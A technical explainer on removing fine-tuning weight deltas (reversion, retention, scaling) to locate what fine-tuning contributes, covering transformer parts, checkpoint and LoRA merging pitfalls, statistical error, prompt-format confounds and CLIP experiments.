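# Removing fine-tuning deltas to see what they contribute

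## What a fine-tuning delta is and what removing it can show

A fine-tuning delta is the difference between a neural network's weights after fine-tuning and its weights before. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what output the network computes from an input. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing network to a task or a style of behaviour. With both sets of weights, researchers can undo part of the change and test the network again to find out which part a new ability depends on. The results are easy to misread, mainly because a network may have more than one way of producing the same answer.

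### How a model acquires a delta

Most language models go through several rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers or images paired with labels. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

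Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each pretrained weight matrix W0 and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W0x + BAx instead of W0x. If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, they cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB by setting r to 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix.

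Write θ0 for the weights of the base model, the model as it was before the fine-tuning under study, and θft for the weights of the tuned model. The delta is

Δ = θft − θ0,

taken weight by weight. If one weight moved from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in the delta is 0.03. With LoRA, the product BA is the delta of its matrix, up to a constant scale factor. The base model need not be fresh from pretraining. For someone who studies a round of reinforcement learning, it is whatever model that round started from.

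Small deltas can matter a great deal. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned the image side of CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, to recognise patterns in synthetic financial charts. Accuracy rose from 13.6% to 98.5%. In the attention weights they examined most closely, the delta was on average about 1% of the size of the original weights.

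Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, write that the delta fully reflects the effects of training after the pretraining stage. This holds when the base and fine-tuned models share an architecture, because they then differ only in their weights. It fails when fine-tuning adds new parts, such as an output layer for a new set of labels, because those weights have no base value to return to. For this reason, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used only models that can learn a task without new parameters. The delta is also not a working model by itself, and an ability that appears after fine-tuning still depends on the base weights.

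### The parts of a transformer

Removal tests often revert every matrix of a certain type at once, so understanding them requires knowing the types of matrix in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. A transformer turns each token, or each patch of an image, into a vector, and every layer then adds something to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and all layers take their input from it and add their output back to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

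Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head has four weight matrices:

- The query and key projections, W_Q and W_K, determine which positions the head draws on. The head multiplies the current position's vector by W_Q and the other available positions' vectors by W_K, takes the dot products, and turns them into proportions that sum to one.
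- The value and output projections, W_V and W_O, determine what the head moves. It multiplies each source vector by W_V and then W_O, weights the results by those proportions, and adds the sum to the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head reads information from is separable from what information it moves. Researchers therefore group the query and key weights (QK) separately from the value and output weights (VO, or OV).

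The grouping has a practical side. W_V and W_O act only through their product. If fine-tuning changes them by ΔV and ΔO, the product changes by

ΔV·W_O + W_V·ΔO + ΔV·ΔO.

Restoring only W_V removes the first and last terms, and restoring only W_O removes the middle and last terms. The last term is present only when both matrices have changed, so the effects of reverting each one separately need not add up to the effect of reverting both.

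The MLP works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form, which multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers often interpret the first matrix as a set of pattern detectors and the second as the vectors the MLP adds when it detects those patterns. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated variant with three matrices.

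Modern models apply layer normalization before each block. It rescales the vector to a standard size, then multiplies each entry by a learned number and, in the original version, adds another. These learned numbers are few, but fine-tuning can change them too. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the scores into probabilities.

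### Removing all of the delta, or some of it

Subtracting the whole delta from the tuned model gives

θft − Δ = θft − (θft − θ0) = θ0,

which is the base model exactly. Hu and colleagues rely on this identity to switch a deployed model between tasks: they subtract one BA, recover W0, and add another. As an experiment, though, full subtraction amounts to a comparison of the base and tuned scores. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on eight image tasks, one at a time, and average accuracy on the task in question rose from 64.8% to 94.0%. Removing the full delta therefore costs 29.2 points, and nobody has to edit a model to know it. The comparison fixes the size of the gain. It gives no hint of where in the weights the gain comes from, or whether half the delta would have done as well.

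Learning more than this requires building models that training did not produce. In the table, m is a mask with a 1 for each chosen weight and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

| Edit | Resulting weights | What the new score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | θft − m⊙Δ | What the tuned model loses without the chosen part |
| Retention | θ0 + m⊙Δ | What the chosen part adds to the base model |
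| Scaling | θ0 + λΔ | How the score changes with the amount of delta |
| Removing an earlier stage | θ2 − Δ1 | What a later stage achieves without the earlier one |

The last row assumes that training took the model from θ0 to θ1 and then to θ2, with stage deltas Δ1 and Δ2. Removing Δ2 from θ2 restores θ1, which already exists, while removing Δ1 gives θ0 + Δ2, a model that neither stage of training produced.

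Reversion and retention both produce a hybrid model, with some weights from the base model and the rest from the tuned one. They are the same operation, since reverting the attention weights is identical to retaining the tuned values of all the other weights. In either case, the excluded weights return to their base values. Setting them to zero would also erase what they held from pretraining, so a drop in the score would combine the effects of losing pretraining and losing fine-tuning.

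Most of this notation comes from two earlier lines of work. Ilharco and colleagues edited models by adding, subtracting and scaling the delta, which they called a task vector, τ, in the form θ + λτ. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced the mask to find where in a network a new skill resides. Their procedure, called grafting, copies the tuned values of a small set of weights onto the base model, which is the retention formula in the table.

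### Removal and negation

Task arithmetic also includes negation, which is easy to confuse with removal. Negation subtracts the delta from the base model, giving θ0 − Δ, or θ0 − λΔ with a strength λ that the experimenter picks. For the weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.53, removal restores 0.50, while negation at full strength lowers it to 0.47, past its starting value.

Ilharco and colleagues use negation to make models forget. On the eight image tasks, it lowered average accuracy to 19.0%, far below the base model's 64.8%. The drop below 64.8% is damage to an ability the model had before fine-tuning, so it cannot count as something fine-tuning contributed. The tuned model's score minus its score after a reversion therefore measures fine-tuning's contribution only if the reversion stops at base values.

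The literature does not consistently distinguish "negation" from "removal", so a paper's formula is a more reliable guide than its wording to which operation it describes. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) presents negation as a mechanism for "targeted behavior removal". *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) defines the negated network as θft − τ and proves that, under certain assumptions, its expected error is higher than the tuned network's. By the identity above, this negated network is the base model, so the result means that fine-tuning helped.

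### Necessity and sufficiency

If a room has two lamps and either gives enough light to read by, you can switch one off and keep reading, so neither lamp is necessary. You can also start in the dark and read after switching on just one, so each lamp is sufficient. The opposite is true of a deposit box that needs two keys. Each key is necessary because the box stays shut without it, and neither is sufficient because one key alone won't open the box.

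Reversion is like switching off one lamp in the lit room, and retention is like switching on one lamp in the dark room. Someone who tried only reversion on the lamps, or only retention on the keys, would wrongly conclude that neither lamp or neither key did anything. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, present the same contrast with OR and AND gates, and warn that evidence that a component is necessary does not imply that it is sufficient, or vice versa. They add that both arrangements can occur in real transformers. A later attention head may depend on an earlier one, as with the keys, and some heads act as backups that take over when another head fails, as with the lamps.

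Sufficiency is always relative to the base model, as Liao and colleagues point out, because the rest of the base network keeps running during every retention test. Sufficiency and necessity also come in degrees. Keeping only part of the delta may recover 40% of the gain, or reverting a part may lower performance by three points. A small drop after removal is a correct finding about one edit in one surrounding network, but according to Liao and colleagues, it is a mistake to conclude that the reverted weights contributed nothing.

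### Editing weights and editing activations

Activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda wrote about, changes a network's activations and leaves its weights alone. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes on a particular input. For example, an experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one MLP, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the same MLP's output with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, the saved output carried information about the landmark. A reversion instead keeps the prompt fixed and changes the network's weights, and the change normally applies at every position in every prompt.

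Activation patching and weight swapping can point to different parts of the network. An activation late in the network reflects the computation of every earlier layer, so replacing the residual stream there also replaces the results of all that computation. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) object in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* that this makes it hard to tell whether a component extracts information or merely passes it along. Swapping weights changes only the operation in question and leaves the earlier computation intact. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Weight Patching* that a module may look decisive in an activation experiment because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, even when training wrote the capability mainly into other weights. Finding out what fine-tuning wrote into the weights, and where, therefore requires editing them,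 while activation patching is better for following a signal through the network on a given set of prompts.

In general, a weight change can be translated only approximately into a change of activations. When a matrix changes by ΔW, its output on input x changes by ΔW·x, which depends on x, whereas activation steering usually adds the same vector for every input. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive such a vector from LoRA deltas by measuring how fast a layer's activations change as the deltas are phased in, then averaging over a sample of inputs. Averaging discards the variation between inputs. Treating the change as linear adds a second error, and their bound on this error grows with the square of the steering strength.

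A vector added to the activations can match a weight change more closely if it depends on the input, but the two are still not equivalent. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that weight edits and activation edits match closely for small changes but can express different functions. In the paper's simplified layer, which outputs x + W·F(x), changing W affects only the second term, while a linear adjustment after the layer acts on the whole sum.

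When a layer is reverted, the layers after it keep their tuned weights but receive inputs that fine-tuning never fitted them to. These later layers may compensate for the missing update, or they may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The score alone cannot separate these effects from the contribution of the reverted weights.

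## How to build the edited model and score it

A removal test compares four models: the base model, the tuned model, a reverted model and a retained model. The comparison is informative only if the models differ only in the chosen weights. A wrong base checkpoint, a rounding step or an unsuitable prompt format can shift a score as much as the edit does. The edit takes only a few lines of code, so most of the work goes into the checkpoints and the evaluation.

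### Confirming the base checkpoint

A delta is meaningful only relative to the checkpoint where training actually started, and published metadata often doesn't identify that checkpoint. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, lets uploaders name a model's parent, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that this field is optional and unverified, and that over 60% of the site's models document no parent. The paper's tool infers parentage by sampling weights at the same positions in two models and computing their cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents another weights-only test, which perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned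 and compressed descendants from independently trained models in its GPT-2 benchmark.

These methods identify a model family more reliably than an exact checkpoint. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie if two closely related bases fit a fine-tuned model about equally well, as can happen with v0.1 and v0.3 of Mistral-7B. A removal test needs the exact base. If training started from v0.3 and the experimenter subtracts v0.1, the delta also contains everything the developer changed between the two versions. The same mistake occurs when someone fine-tunes a chat model and then compares the result with the pretrained model from which the chat model was trained.

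The training configuration is the best evidence of which base model was fine-tuned. If it is unavailable, any weights frozen during fine-tuning can be used to check the base, because their delta must be exactly zero. A nonzero delta in a frozen layer means the base is wrong or a file conversion altered the weights.

### Aligning the weights and merging adapters

Checkpoint files store weights as named arrays, or tensors, and two files can hold the same weights under different names or in a different order. Bin Adil and Aamir encountered this with GGUF, a file format common for running models on personal computers. Converting a Llama-type model to GGUF reorders the rows of its query and key matrices, so subtracting the converted file from the original compares mismatched weights and gives a large, meaningless delta. Some formats also store the query, key and value projections as one tall matrix,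 so a mask for the value weights has to select rows rather than a whole tensor.

Precision matters because deltas are small. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has gaps between neighbouring values of roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of the value. The next BF16 number above 0.5 is about 0.5039. If fine-tuning adds 0.001 to a weight of 0.5, rounding to BF16 erases the change. Experimenters should therefore load both checkpoints in 32-bit precision (FP32) before doing arithmetic on them.

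If the fine-tuning used LoRA, the next step is to merge the adapter, which means adding its scaled product BA to the frozen weights. Several details can go wrong here:

- **Scale.** The original implementation by Hu and colleagues multiplies BA by α/r, where α is a constant and r is the rank. The documentation of PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, also describes a variant that uses α/√r. With α = r = 16, the two factors are 1 and 4, so the wrong one gives a delta four times too large or too small.
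- **Weights outside the adapter.** PEFT can also train biases and whole modules, such as a classifier, alongside the LoRA matrices. These changes belong to the delta, and a script that computes only BA misses them.
- **Altered starting weights.** Standard LoRA starts with B at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. Some initialisation methods, including OLoRA and LoRA-GA, modify the base weights before training begins. The frozen weights under the adapter are then no longer the original ones.

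Merging first and then subtracting the original checkpoint handles all of these, provided that the merge is correct. The merge should also use FP32. In *Model merging leads to different output*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user with an FP32 adapter and a BF16 base found that only about 10% of the final activations were identical after merging, and a reply called some loss of precision inevitable. The comparison should therefore use the merged model as the tuned model, rather than the base with a separate adapter attached.

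### Building the models and checking them

With aligned weights, the construction is short. In this pseudocode, the mask is true for every chosen weight:

```
base  = load(base_checkpoint, precision = FP32)
tuned = load(tuned_checkpoint, precision = FP32)
if tuned has an adapter:
    tuned = merge(tuned)
require same tensor names and shapes in base and tuned

for each tensor p:
    delta[p]    = tuned[p] - base[p]
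    mask[p]     = choose_weights(p)
    reverted[p] = where(mask[p], base[p],  tuned[p])
    retained[p] = where(mask[p], tuned[p], base[p])

for model in [base, tuned, reverted, retained]:
    results[model] = evaluate(model, same_items, same_settings)
```

The code copies the stored base values instead of subtracting the delta, using Sun and colleagues' replacement rule. Copying is safer because computers round after each operation, so tuned − (tuned − base) can differ from the base value in the last digit. The delta still shows how much each part changed, and some edits, such as scaling, require it.

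Two checks should precede any real experiment. Reverting with an empty mask must reproduce the tuned model's scores, and reverting with a full mask must reproduce the base model's. For retention, the expected results are swapped. If either check fails, the code has usually skipped a tensor, attached an adapter twice or loaded a different tokenizer or configuration with the edited model.

It is best to compare the weights before the scores, because identical weights do not guarantee identical outputs. Even greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, depends on rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the hardware adds numbers in a different order depending on how many prompts it processes at once, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*,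 Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, the standard deviation of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model's accuracy across these combinations was 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. In FP32, the figures were 0 and 0.12.

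All four models therefore need the same precision, hardware and batch size. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, and got different outputs on 49% to 100% of prompts across their evaluations. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, these differences rarely changed correctness on the coding benchmark HumanEval. The two versions produced identical text for only 26.2% of problems but had the same pass-or-fail outcome on 97.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however, 19% of the model's answers switched between right and wrong.

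Both checks test only the empty and full masks, and they miss two serious errors. If the experimenter loaded the wrong base model, a full mask will reproduce it and the check will still pass. Both checks will also pass if a mask meant for the value weights selects the key weights instead. The experimenter can catch many errors of this second kind by checking, for each tensor, that the number of weights that differ between the reverted and tuned models equals the number of masked weights with a nonzero delta.

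### Choosing the mask

The mask determines what question the test answers. The common choices differ mainly in how finely they divide the network.

| Mask | Weights it covers | Main use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | All weights in one layer or a run of layers | Finding the depth at which changes matter | Mixes attention and MLP changes |
| Module | One type of matrix, such as VO or MLP, in every tuned layer | Comparing functions within the network | Groups differ in size |
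| Head | One head's slices of the attention matrices | Finding individual heads that matter | Heads may share key and value weights |
| Neuron | One hidden unit's weights in an MLP | Fine localisation | Large models have hundreds of thousands |
| Singular direction | One simple pattern within a matrix's delta | Testing changes spread across a whole matrix | Easy to remove pretrained content too |
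| Random entries | Randomly chosen weights | Control for the other masks | Says nothing about location by itself |

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) runs both the base and the tuned version of each layer on the tuned model's activations, and calls the difference between the two outputs the fine-tuning component. Reverting a single layer subtracts exactly this component from the residual stream at that point. *TuCo* uses the components' size to measure how strongly fine-tuning affects an individual response. Size alone does not determine the effect on a score, however, because a large change can be irrelevant to the task and a small one can decide the answer.

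Module masks make it easy to compare groups of very different sizes. In each CLIP layer that Liao and colleagues tested, the MLP matrices hold four times as many weights as the value and output (VO) matrices combined. If the MLP deltas recover more of the gain, this may be partly because there are more of them. Random masks help control for this difference. Liao and colleagues drew ten for their VO masks, keeping the same number of delta entries in each layer, one sixth of the eligible ones, and leaving all biases and normalization weights at base values. These controls match the number of changes but not their size. If fine-tuning moved the VO weights further than the others, a VO mask would still carry more of the delta than its control, so it would be useful to add a second control matched on total squared change.

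A mask over heads or neurons has to cover units that make sense on their own. Sun and colleagues define a neuron in a gated MLP as one column of each of the two input matrices and one row of the output matrix, so the mask covers both the weights that detect its pattern and the vector it adds. Because testing every neuron individually is slow, they first screen neurons with a gradient-based approximation. If a mask is selected by its score, the final result should be reported on different items, because the selection score partly reflects luck.

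A singular direction comes from a factorisation that writes a matrix's delta as a sum of simple patterns,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u and v vectors have length one and the numbers σ give each pattern's strength, largest first. Subtracting σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ from the tuned matrix reverts the strongest pattern and leaves the rest of the delta in place. Projecting the direction out of the tuned matrix, with (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)W, is a different edit, because it also deletes whatever pretraining wrote in that direction. Liao and colleagues used a projection of this kind on the output matrices of attention heads. In their chart model, the tuned weights' content along the selected directions was on average 28.4 times as large as the delta's, so the edit mostly removed pretrained content. They compared it with the removal of random directions from the same heads, which shows whether the chosen directions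 matter but does not turn the projection into a reversion.

### Biases, normalization, embeddings and shared weights

A label such as "attention reverted" can describe several different edits, because some weights, such as biases (constants added after a matrix multiplication), do not clearly belong to one group. Liao and colleagues' VO reversion left the output projection's bias tuned, while their standard VO retention included it, so the two masks were not quite the same. Reverting all the biases as well changed the retained model's accuracy by only about a quarter of a point on two of the datasets. The difference could be larger in a model whose biases moved further, so it helps to state the convention, which takes only a sentence.

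Layer normalization raises the same issue because its learned multipliers scale the input to an attention block or MLP. Reverting a block but not its normalization gives the base matrices an input scaled for the tuned ones. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the normalization deltas recovered none of the accuracy gain. That result justifies leaving the normalization parameters at their base values in those models, but other fine-tuning recipes may change them more.

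Some language models use the same embedding matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, so reverting it alters both ends of the network. If fine-tuning added new tokens, their embedding rows have no base values. The experimenter can keep these rows or avoid prompts that use them, but must make the same choice for all four models.

Many recent models also share key and value weights between heads to save memory, which is called grouped-query attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 32 query heads share eight sets of key and value weights, so reverting one set affects four heads. Sun and colleagues avoid this by including only the query and output weights in a head's mask, but the test then cannot detect anything a head gained through its key or value weights. To include those weights, the mask has to cover the whole group of heads.

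### Why the deltas of two matrices do not add up

Because a head's value and output matrices act only through their product, the effects of editing each one separately need not add up. With vectors written as columns, the tuned product is

(W_O + ΔO)(W_V + ΔV) = W_O·W_V + W_O·ΔV + ΔO·W_V + ΔO·ΔV.

The first term on the right is the base product, and the other three make up the change.

For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers, with W_O = 2, W_V = 3, ΔO = 0.5 and ΔV = 1. Fine-tuning raises the product W_O W_V from 2 × 3 = 6 to 2.5 × 4 = 10, a change of 4.

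| Edit | Product | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retain ΔV only | 2 × 4 = 8 | Gains 2 |
| Retain ΔO only | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 | Gains 1.5 |
| Revert ΔV only | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 | Loses 2.5 |
| Revert ΔO only | 2 × 4 = 8 | Loses 2 |

The gains from retaining one delta at a time sum to 3.5, and the losses from reverting one at a time sum to 4.5, but the true change is 4. The sums are off because the gains omit ΔO·ΔV, which is 0.5 here, and the losses count it twice.

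When deltas are about 1% of the size of the weights, ΔO·ΔV is usually around a hundredth the size of the other two terms, so the discrepancy is minor. Those two terms still matter. A large ΔV has no effect if W_O maps its output to zero, so the size of one matrix's delta is a poor guide to its effect. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply each head's matrices first and subtract the base product from the tuned one, which captures all three terms.

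An edit to the product of a head's two matrices can't always be implemented exactly by a pair of matrices of the original size. The two matrices pass information through a narrow middle layer, which is 64 numbers wide in the CLIP models. Liao and colleagues note that adding a few selected patterns from the product's delta to the base product can require a wider layer.

The same algebra applies wherever the network multiplies changed weights together, as with the query and key matrices, or a normalization multiplier followed by a projection. Reverting both sets of weights in a pair together avoids dividing their joint effect arbitrarily between them. Across larger parts of the network, nonlinear functions add more interactions, so the performance lost by reverting each part separately rarely sums to the full gain from fine-tuning.

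### Removal cost and recovery

For any score S where higher is better, the two main measures are

removal cost = S(θft) − S(θft − m⊙Δ)

recovery = [S(θ0 + m⊙Δ) − S(θ0)] / [S(θft) − S(θ0)].

Removal cost has the units of the score, such as percentage points. Recovery is a share of the full gain, so it is 0 if the retained part adds nothing to the base model and 1 if it supplies the whole gain. Recovery is negative if the retained part hurts the base model, and it exceeds 1 if the retained part works better without the rest of the delta. For a loss, where lower is better, the signs in the removal cost are reversed. The formula for recovery stays the same because its numerator and denominator both change sign.

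Reverting one part is the same as retaining everything else, so the recovery of everything outside the mask equals 1 minus the fraction of the full gain lost by reverting what is inside it. If the full gain is 30 points and reverting attention lowers the score by 6, the rest of the delta recovers 80% of the gain. How much attention would recover alone can't be inferred from this result, and measuring it requires building the model that retains only the attention delta.

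The following invented example applies a single mask to a model and tests it on three benchmarks of 500 items each.

| Benchmark | Base | Tuned | Reverted | Retained | Gain | Removal cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.0% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.0% | 30.0 | 6.0 | 50% |
| Coding | 30.0% | 42.0% | 33.0% | 34.8% | 12.0 | 9.0 | 40% |
| General knowledge | 61.0% | 61.6% | 61.2% | 62.2% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 200% |

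The 200% recovery on general knowledge rests on very few answers. The tuned model got three more items right than the base model, and the retained model got six more. If the tuned model had missed two more items, its gain would have been one item and recovery would have been 600%. With three more misses, recovery would have been undefined, and with four it would have been −600%. On mathematics, three more misses by the tuned model would have moved recovery only from 50% to 51%.

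Averaging the three percentages gives a recovery of 97%, which doesn't describe any of the benchmarks. Dividing the summed improvements of the retained model by the summed gains gives 49%, which is more sensible but hides differences between tasks. It is better to set a minimum gain before running the edits and report only raw scores for benchmarks where the gain is smaller. Liao and colleagues' original protocol required a gain of at least 20 points on the standard datasets, and they replaced one planned dataset because the base model already scored too high on it to gain that much.

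### Accuracy, loss and margin

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. Cross-entropy loss is more sensitive. For each item, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Margin is the correct answer's raw score, before conversion to a probability, minus the highest raw score of any wrong answer.

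Suppose a question has two options, and reverting some weights lowers the model's probability for the correct one from 0.95 to 0.60. Accuracy stays the same because the model still picks the right answer, but the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.51 and the margin falls from 2.94 to 0.41. The reverted weights evidently contributed something. Liao and colleagues saw this on their charts, where reverting VO left accuracy unchanged but cut the average margin from 7.6 to 6.1.

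Both continuous measures reflect more than accuracy. A few confidently wrong answers can dominate the average loss, which can also rise when a model becomes less confident but no less able. Margins depend on the scale of a model's raw scores, so they are hard to compare across architectures. For longer texts, experimenters can compute the loss on a reference answer, but this also penalises a model for preferring different wording. Reporting accuracy with at least one continuous measure makes these cases easier to recognise.

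### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained, so its score would vary with a different selection. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for items scored right or wrong as

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. For an accuracy of 70% on 500 items, this is 2.0 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way. Treating two models' scores as independent makes the error of their difference larger still. For the 70% and 64% in the mathematics example, it is 3.0 points, giving an interval from roughly 0.2 to 11.8 for the 6-point removal cost.

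Both models answered the same questions, however, so their scores are not independent. A paired analysis subtracts the models' results item by item and calculates the error from those differences. If the reversion turned 40 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the score would still fall by 6 points, but the standard error of that difference would drop to 1.4 points and the interval would narrow to between 3.3 and 8.7. Pairing helps less when the models' results differ on more questions. If 130 right answers had turned wrong and 100 wrong answers had turned right, the paired error would again be 3.0 points.

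When only overall scores are available, the paired standard error of a difference between two models can be approximated by the standard error of one model's score. This rule of thumb comes from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) and is based on many pairs of models. On 500 items at 70% accuracy, a drop of less than about 4 points after removing a delta would then be indistinguishable from noise.

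Some of that noise comes from the model rather than the questions, because a model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Averaging several answers per item reduces this sampling noise. Wang found that it was larger than the noise from the choice of questions in most comparisons, and about six times as large for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. In that case, averaging 36 answers per item would cut the total error to about a quarter of its size. Repeated sampling is likely to help in removal tests, because a reverted model and its tuned original also share most of their weights.

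Miller advises against changing the sampling temperature, including switching to greedy decoding, just to reduce this noise. Greedy decoding changes the model's behaviour and turns a 51% chance of a correct answer into a certainty. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, it triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot remove. When the test scores only a single token, using the probability of the correct answer as the score removes the noise without changing the temperature.

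Recovery is a ratio of differences, which makes its error harder to calculate by formula. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but allows for it with complicated estimators, and recovery is a good candidate. A paired bootstrap for a 500-item benchmark works as follows:

1. Draw 500 items at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the scores of all four models on exactly those items, then the removal cost and recovery.
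3. Repeat this many times. Liao and colleagues used 2,000 resamples.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the gain is close to zero, some resamples will have a zero or negative denominator, and the interval for recovery will be extremely wide or meaningless. This confirms that the ratio is not worth reporting.

Benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. A model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, so resampling should draw whole groups. For DROP, a reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) compares models using tables of item scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The same test here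 would run the tuned model twice and calculate a removal cost between the runs. An interval that clearly excludes zero would point to a fault in the evaluation or to error bars that are too small.

These intervals all describe one tuned model on a sample of questions and don't cover variation in training. Repeating the fine-tuning with another random seed could distribute the change differently across the weights. Random masks add further variation, which Liao and colleagues report separately as the range over ten masks.

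### When the prompt format hides an ability

Fine-tuning often teaches a model how to present an answer as well as how to find it. An automatic grader may look for the final answer in a box or after a set phrase, and a reverted model can stop using that format while still solving the problem. Wang lists prompt formatting and answer extraction among the sources of variation in scores. In a removal test, these can distort the comparison more than ordinary noise does, because they may affect the reverted model much more than the tuned one.

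Suppose a tuned model scores 70% on 500 math problems and the reverted model scores 46%. The grader found no answer in 90 of the reverted model's responses, but the experimenter reads them and finds that 75 contain the correct result in plain prose. Counting those 75 as correct raises the reverted model's score to 61% and narrows the gap from 24 points to 9, so most of the apparent loss of mathematical ability was a loss of formatting.

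Chat templates cause similar problems. A template wraps each message in special markers that show who is speaking and where a turn ends, and during fine-tuning the model learns to stop at the right marker. A reverted model may fail to stop, invent another question and answer that too. A grader that takes the last number in the output will then grade the answer to the invented question. Removing the template can bias the comparison against the tuned model, which may depend on it. Du and colleagues used bare prompts and note that their scores are a lower bound on what each model could score with its own template.

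Format failures in the base model also distort recovery. If the base model gets many problems right but formats the answers incorrectly, its score is too low and the measured gain is too high. The part of the delta that is kept could then recover most of the "mathematics" gain by making the model box its answers.

The main comparison should use the same template and grader for all four models, and report the share of responses without a readable answer beside each score. Repeating the evaluation with a bare prompt, or with a few worked examples in the answer format, shows whether the drop in score after removal depends on how the questions are presented. For multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities of the options avoids having to extract an answer from text, although the prompt can still influence those probabilities. If the drop nearly disappears under a more forgiving format,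 the removed deltas mainly supplied the format. If the drop persists and the responses are readable but wrong, a lost ability is the more likely explanation. Incoherent text suggests that the edit damaged the model more generally.

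## When removing an update costs little although it could supply the gain

Even with a sound evaluation, there are at least two possible reasons why removing an update barely reduces performance. The reverted weights may have learned nothing useful for the task, or what they learned may be redundant because the rest of the delta also supplies it. Reversion alone doesn't show which is true. In their October 2026 study of CLIP image classifiers, Liao and colleagues ran both reversion and retention on the same groups of weights, and found that updates that looked dispensable could often supply much of the gain by themselves.

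### The CLIP experiments

CLIP classifies an image by turning it into a vector and picking the class whose text description has the most similar vector. Liao and colleagues kept the text vectors fixed and fine-tuned only the last six transformer blocks on the image side. Four of their five settings use ViT-L/14, which has 24 blocks. On Charts, the model learned to recognize 13 patterns in synthetic financial charts from 400 images of each. The other three datasets cover 102 kinds of flower (Flowers102), ten types of land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) and 100 types of aircraft (Aircraft). The fifth setting repeats Flowers102 with the smaller ViT-B/16. The Charts test set has 780 images, and the others have 2,000 each.

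On Charts, where tuning had raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%, reverting the value and output (VO) updates in all six blocks caused no measured drop in accuracy (95% interval −0.8 to 0.8 points). In two more training runs with other random seeds, accuracy rose by 0.3 and 0.1 points after the same reversion. Yet the VO updates could supply most of the gain on their own. A model that kept them and reverted everything else scored 82.2%, recovering 80.8% of the full gain.

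The overlap is even clearer between attention as a whole and the MLPs, because either half of the delta is nearly enough on its own. Reverting both the VO and the query-key (QK) updates lowered the score by 0.9 points, to 97.6%, and reverting the MLP updates lowered it by 1.4 points, to 97.1%.

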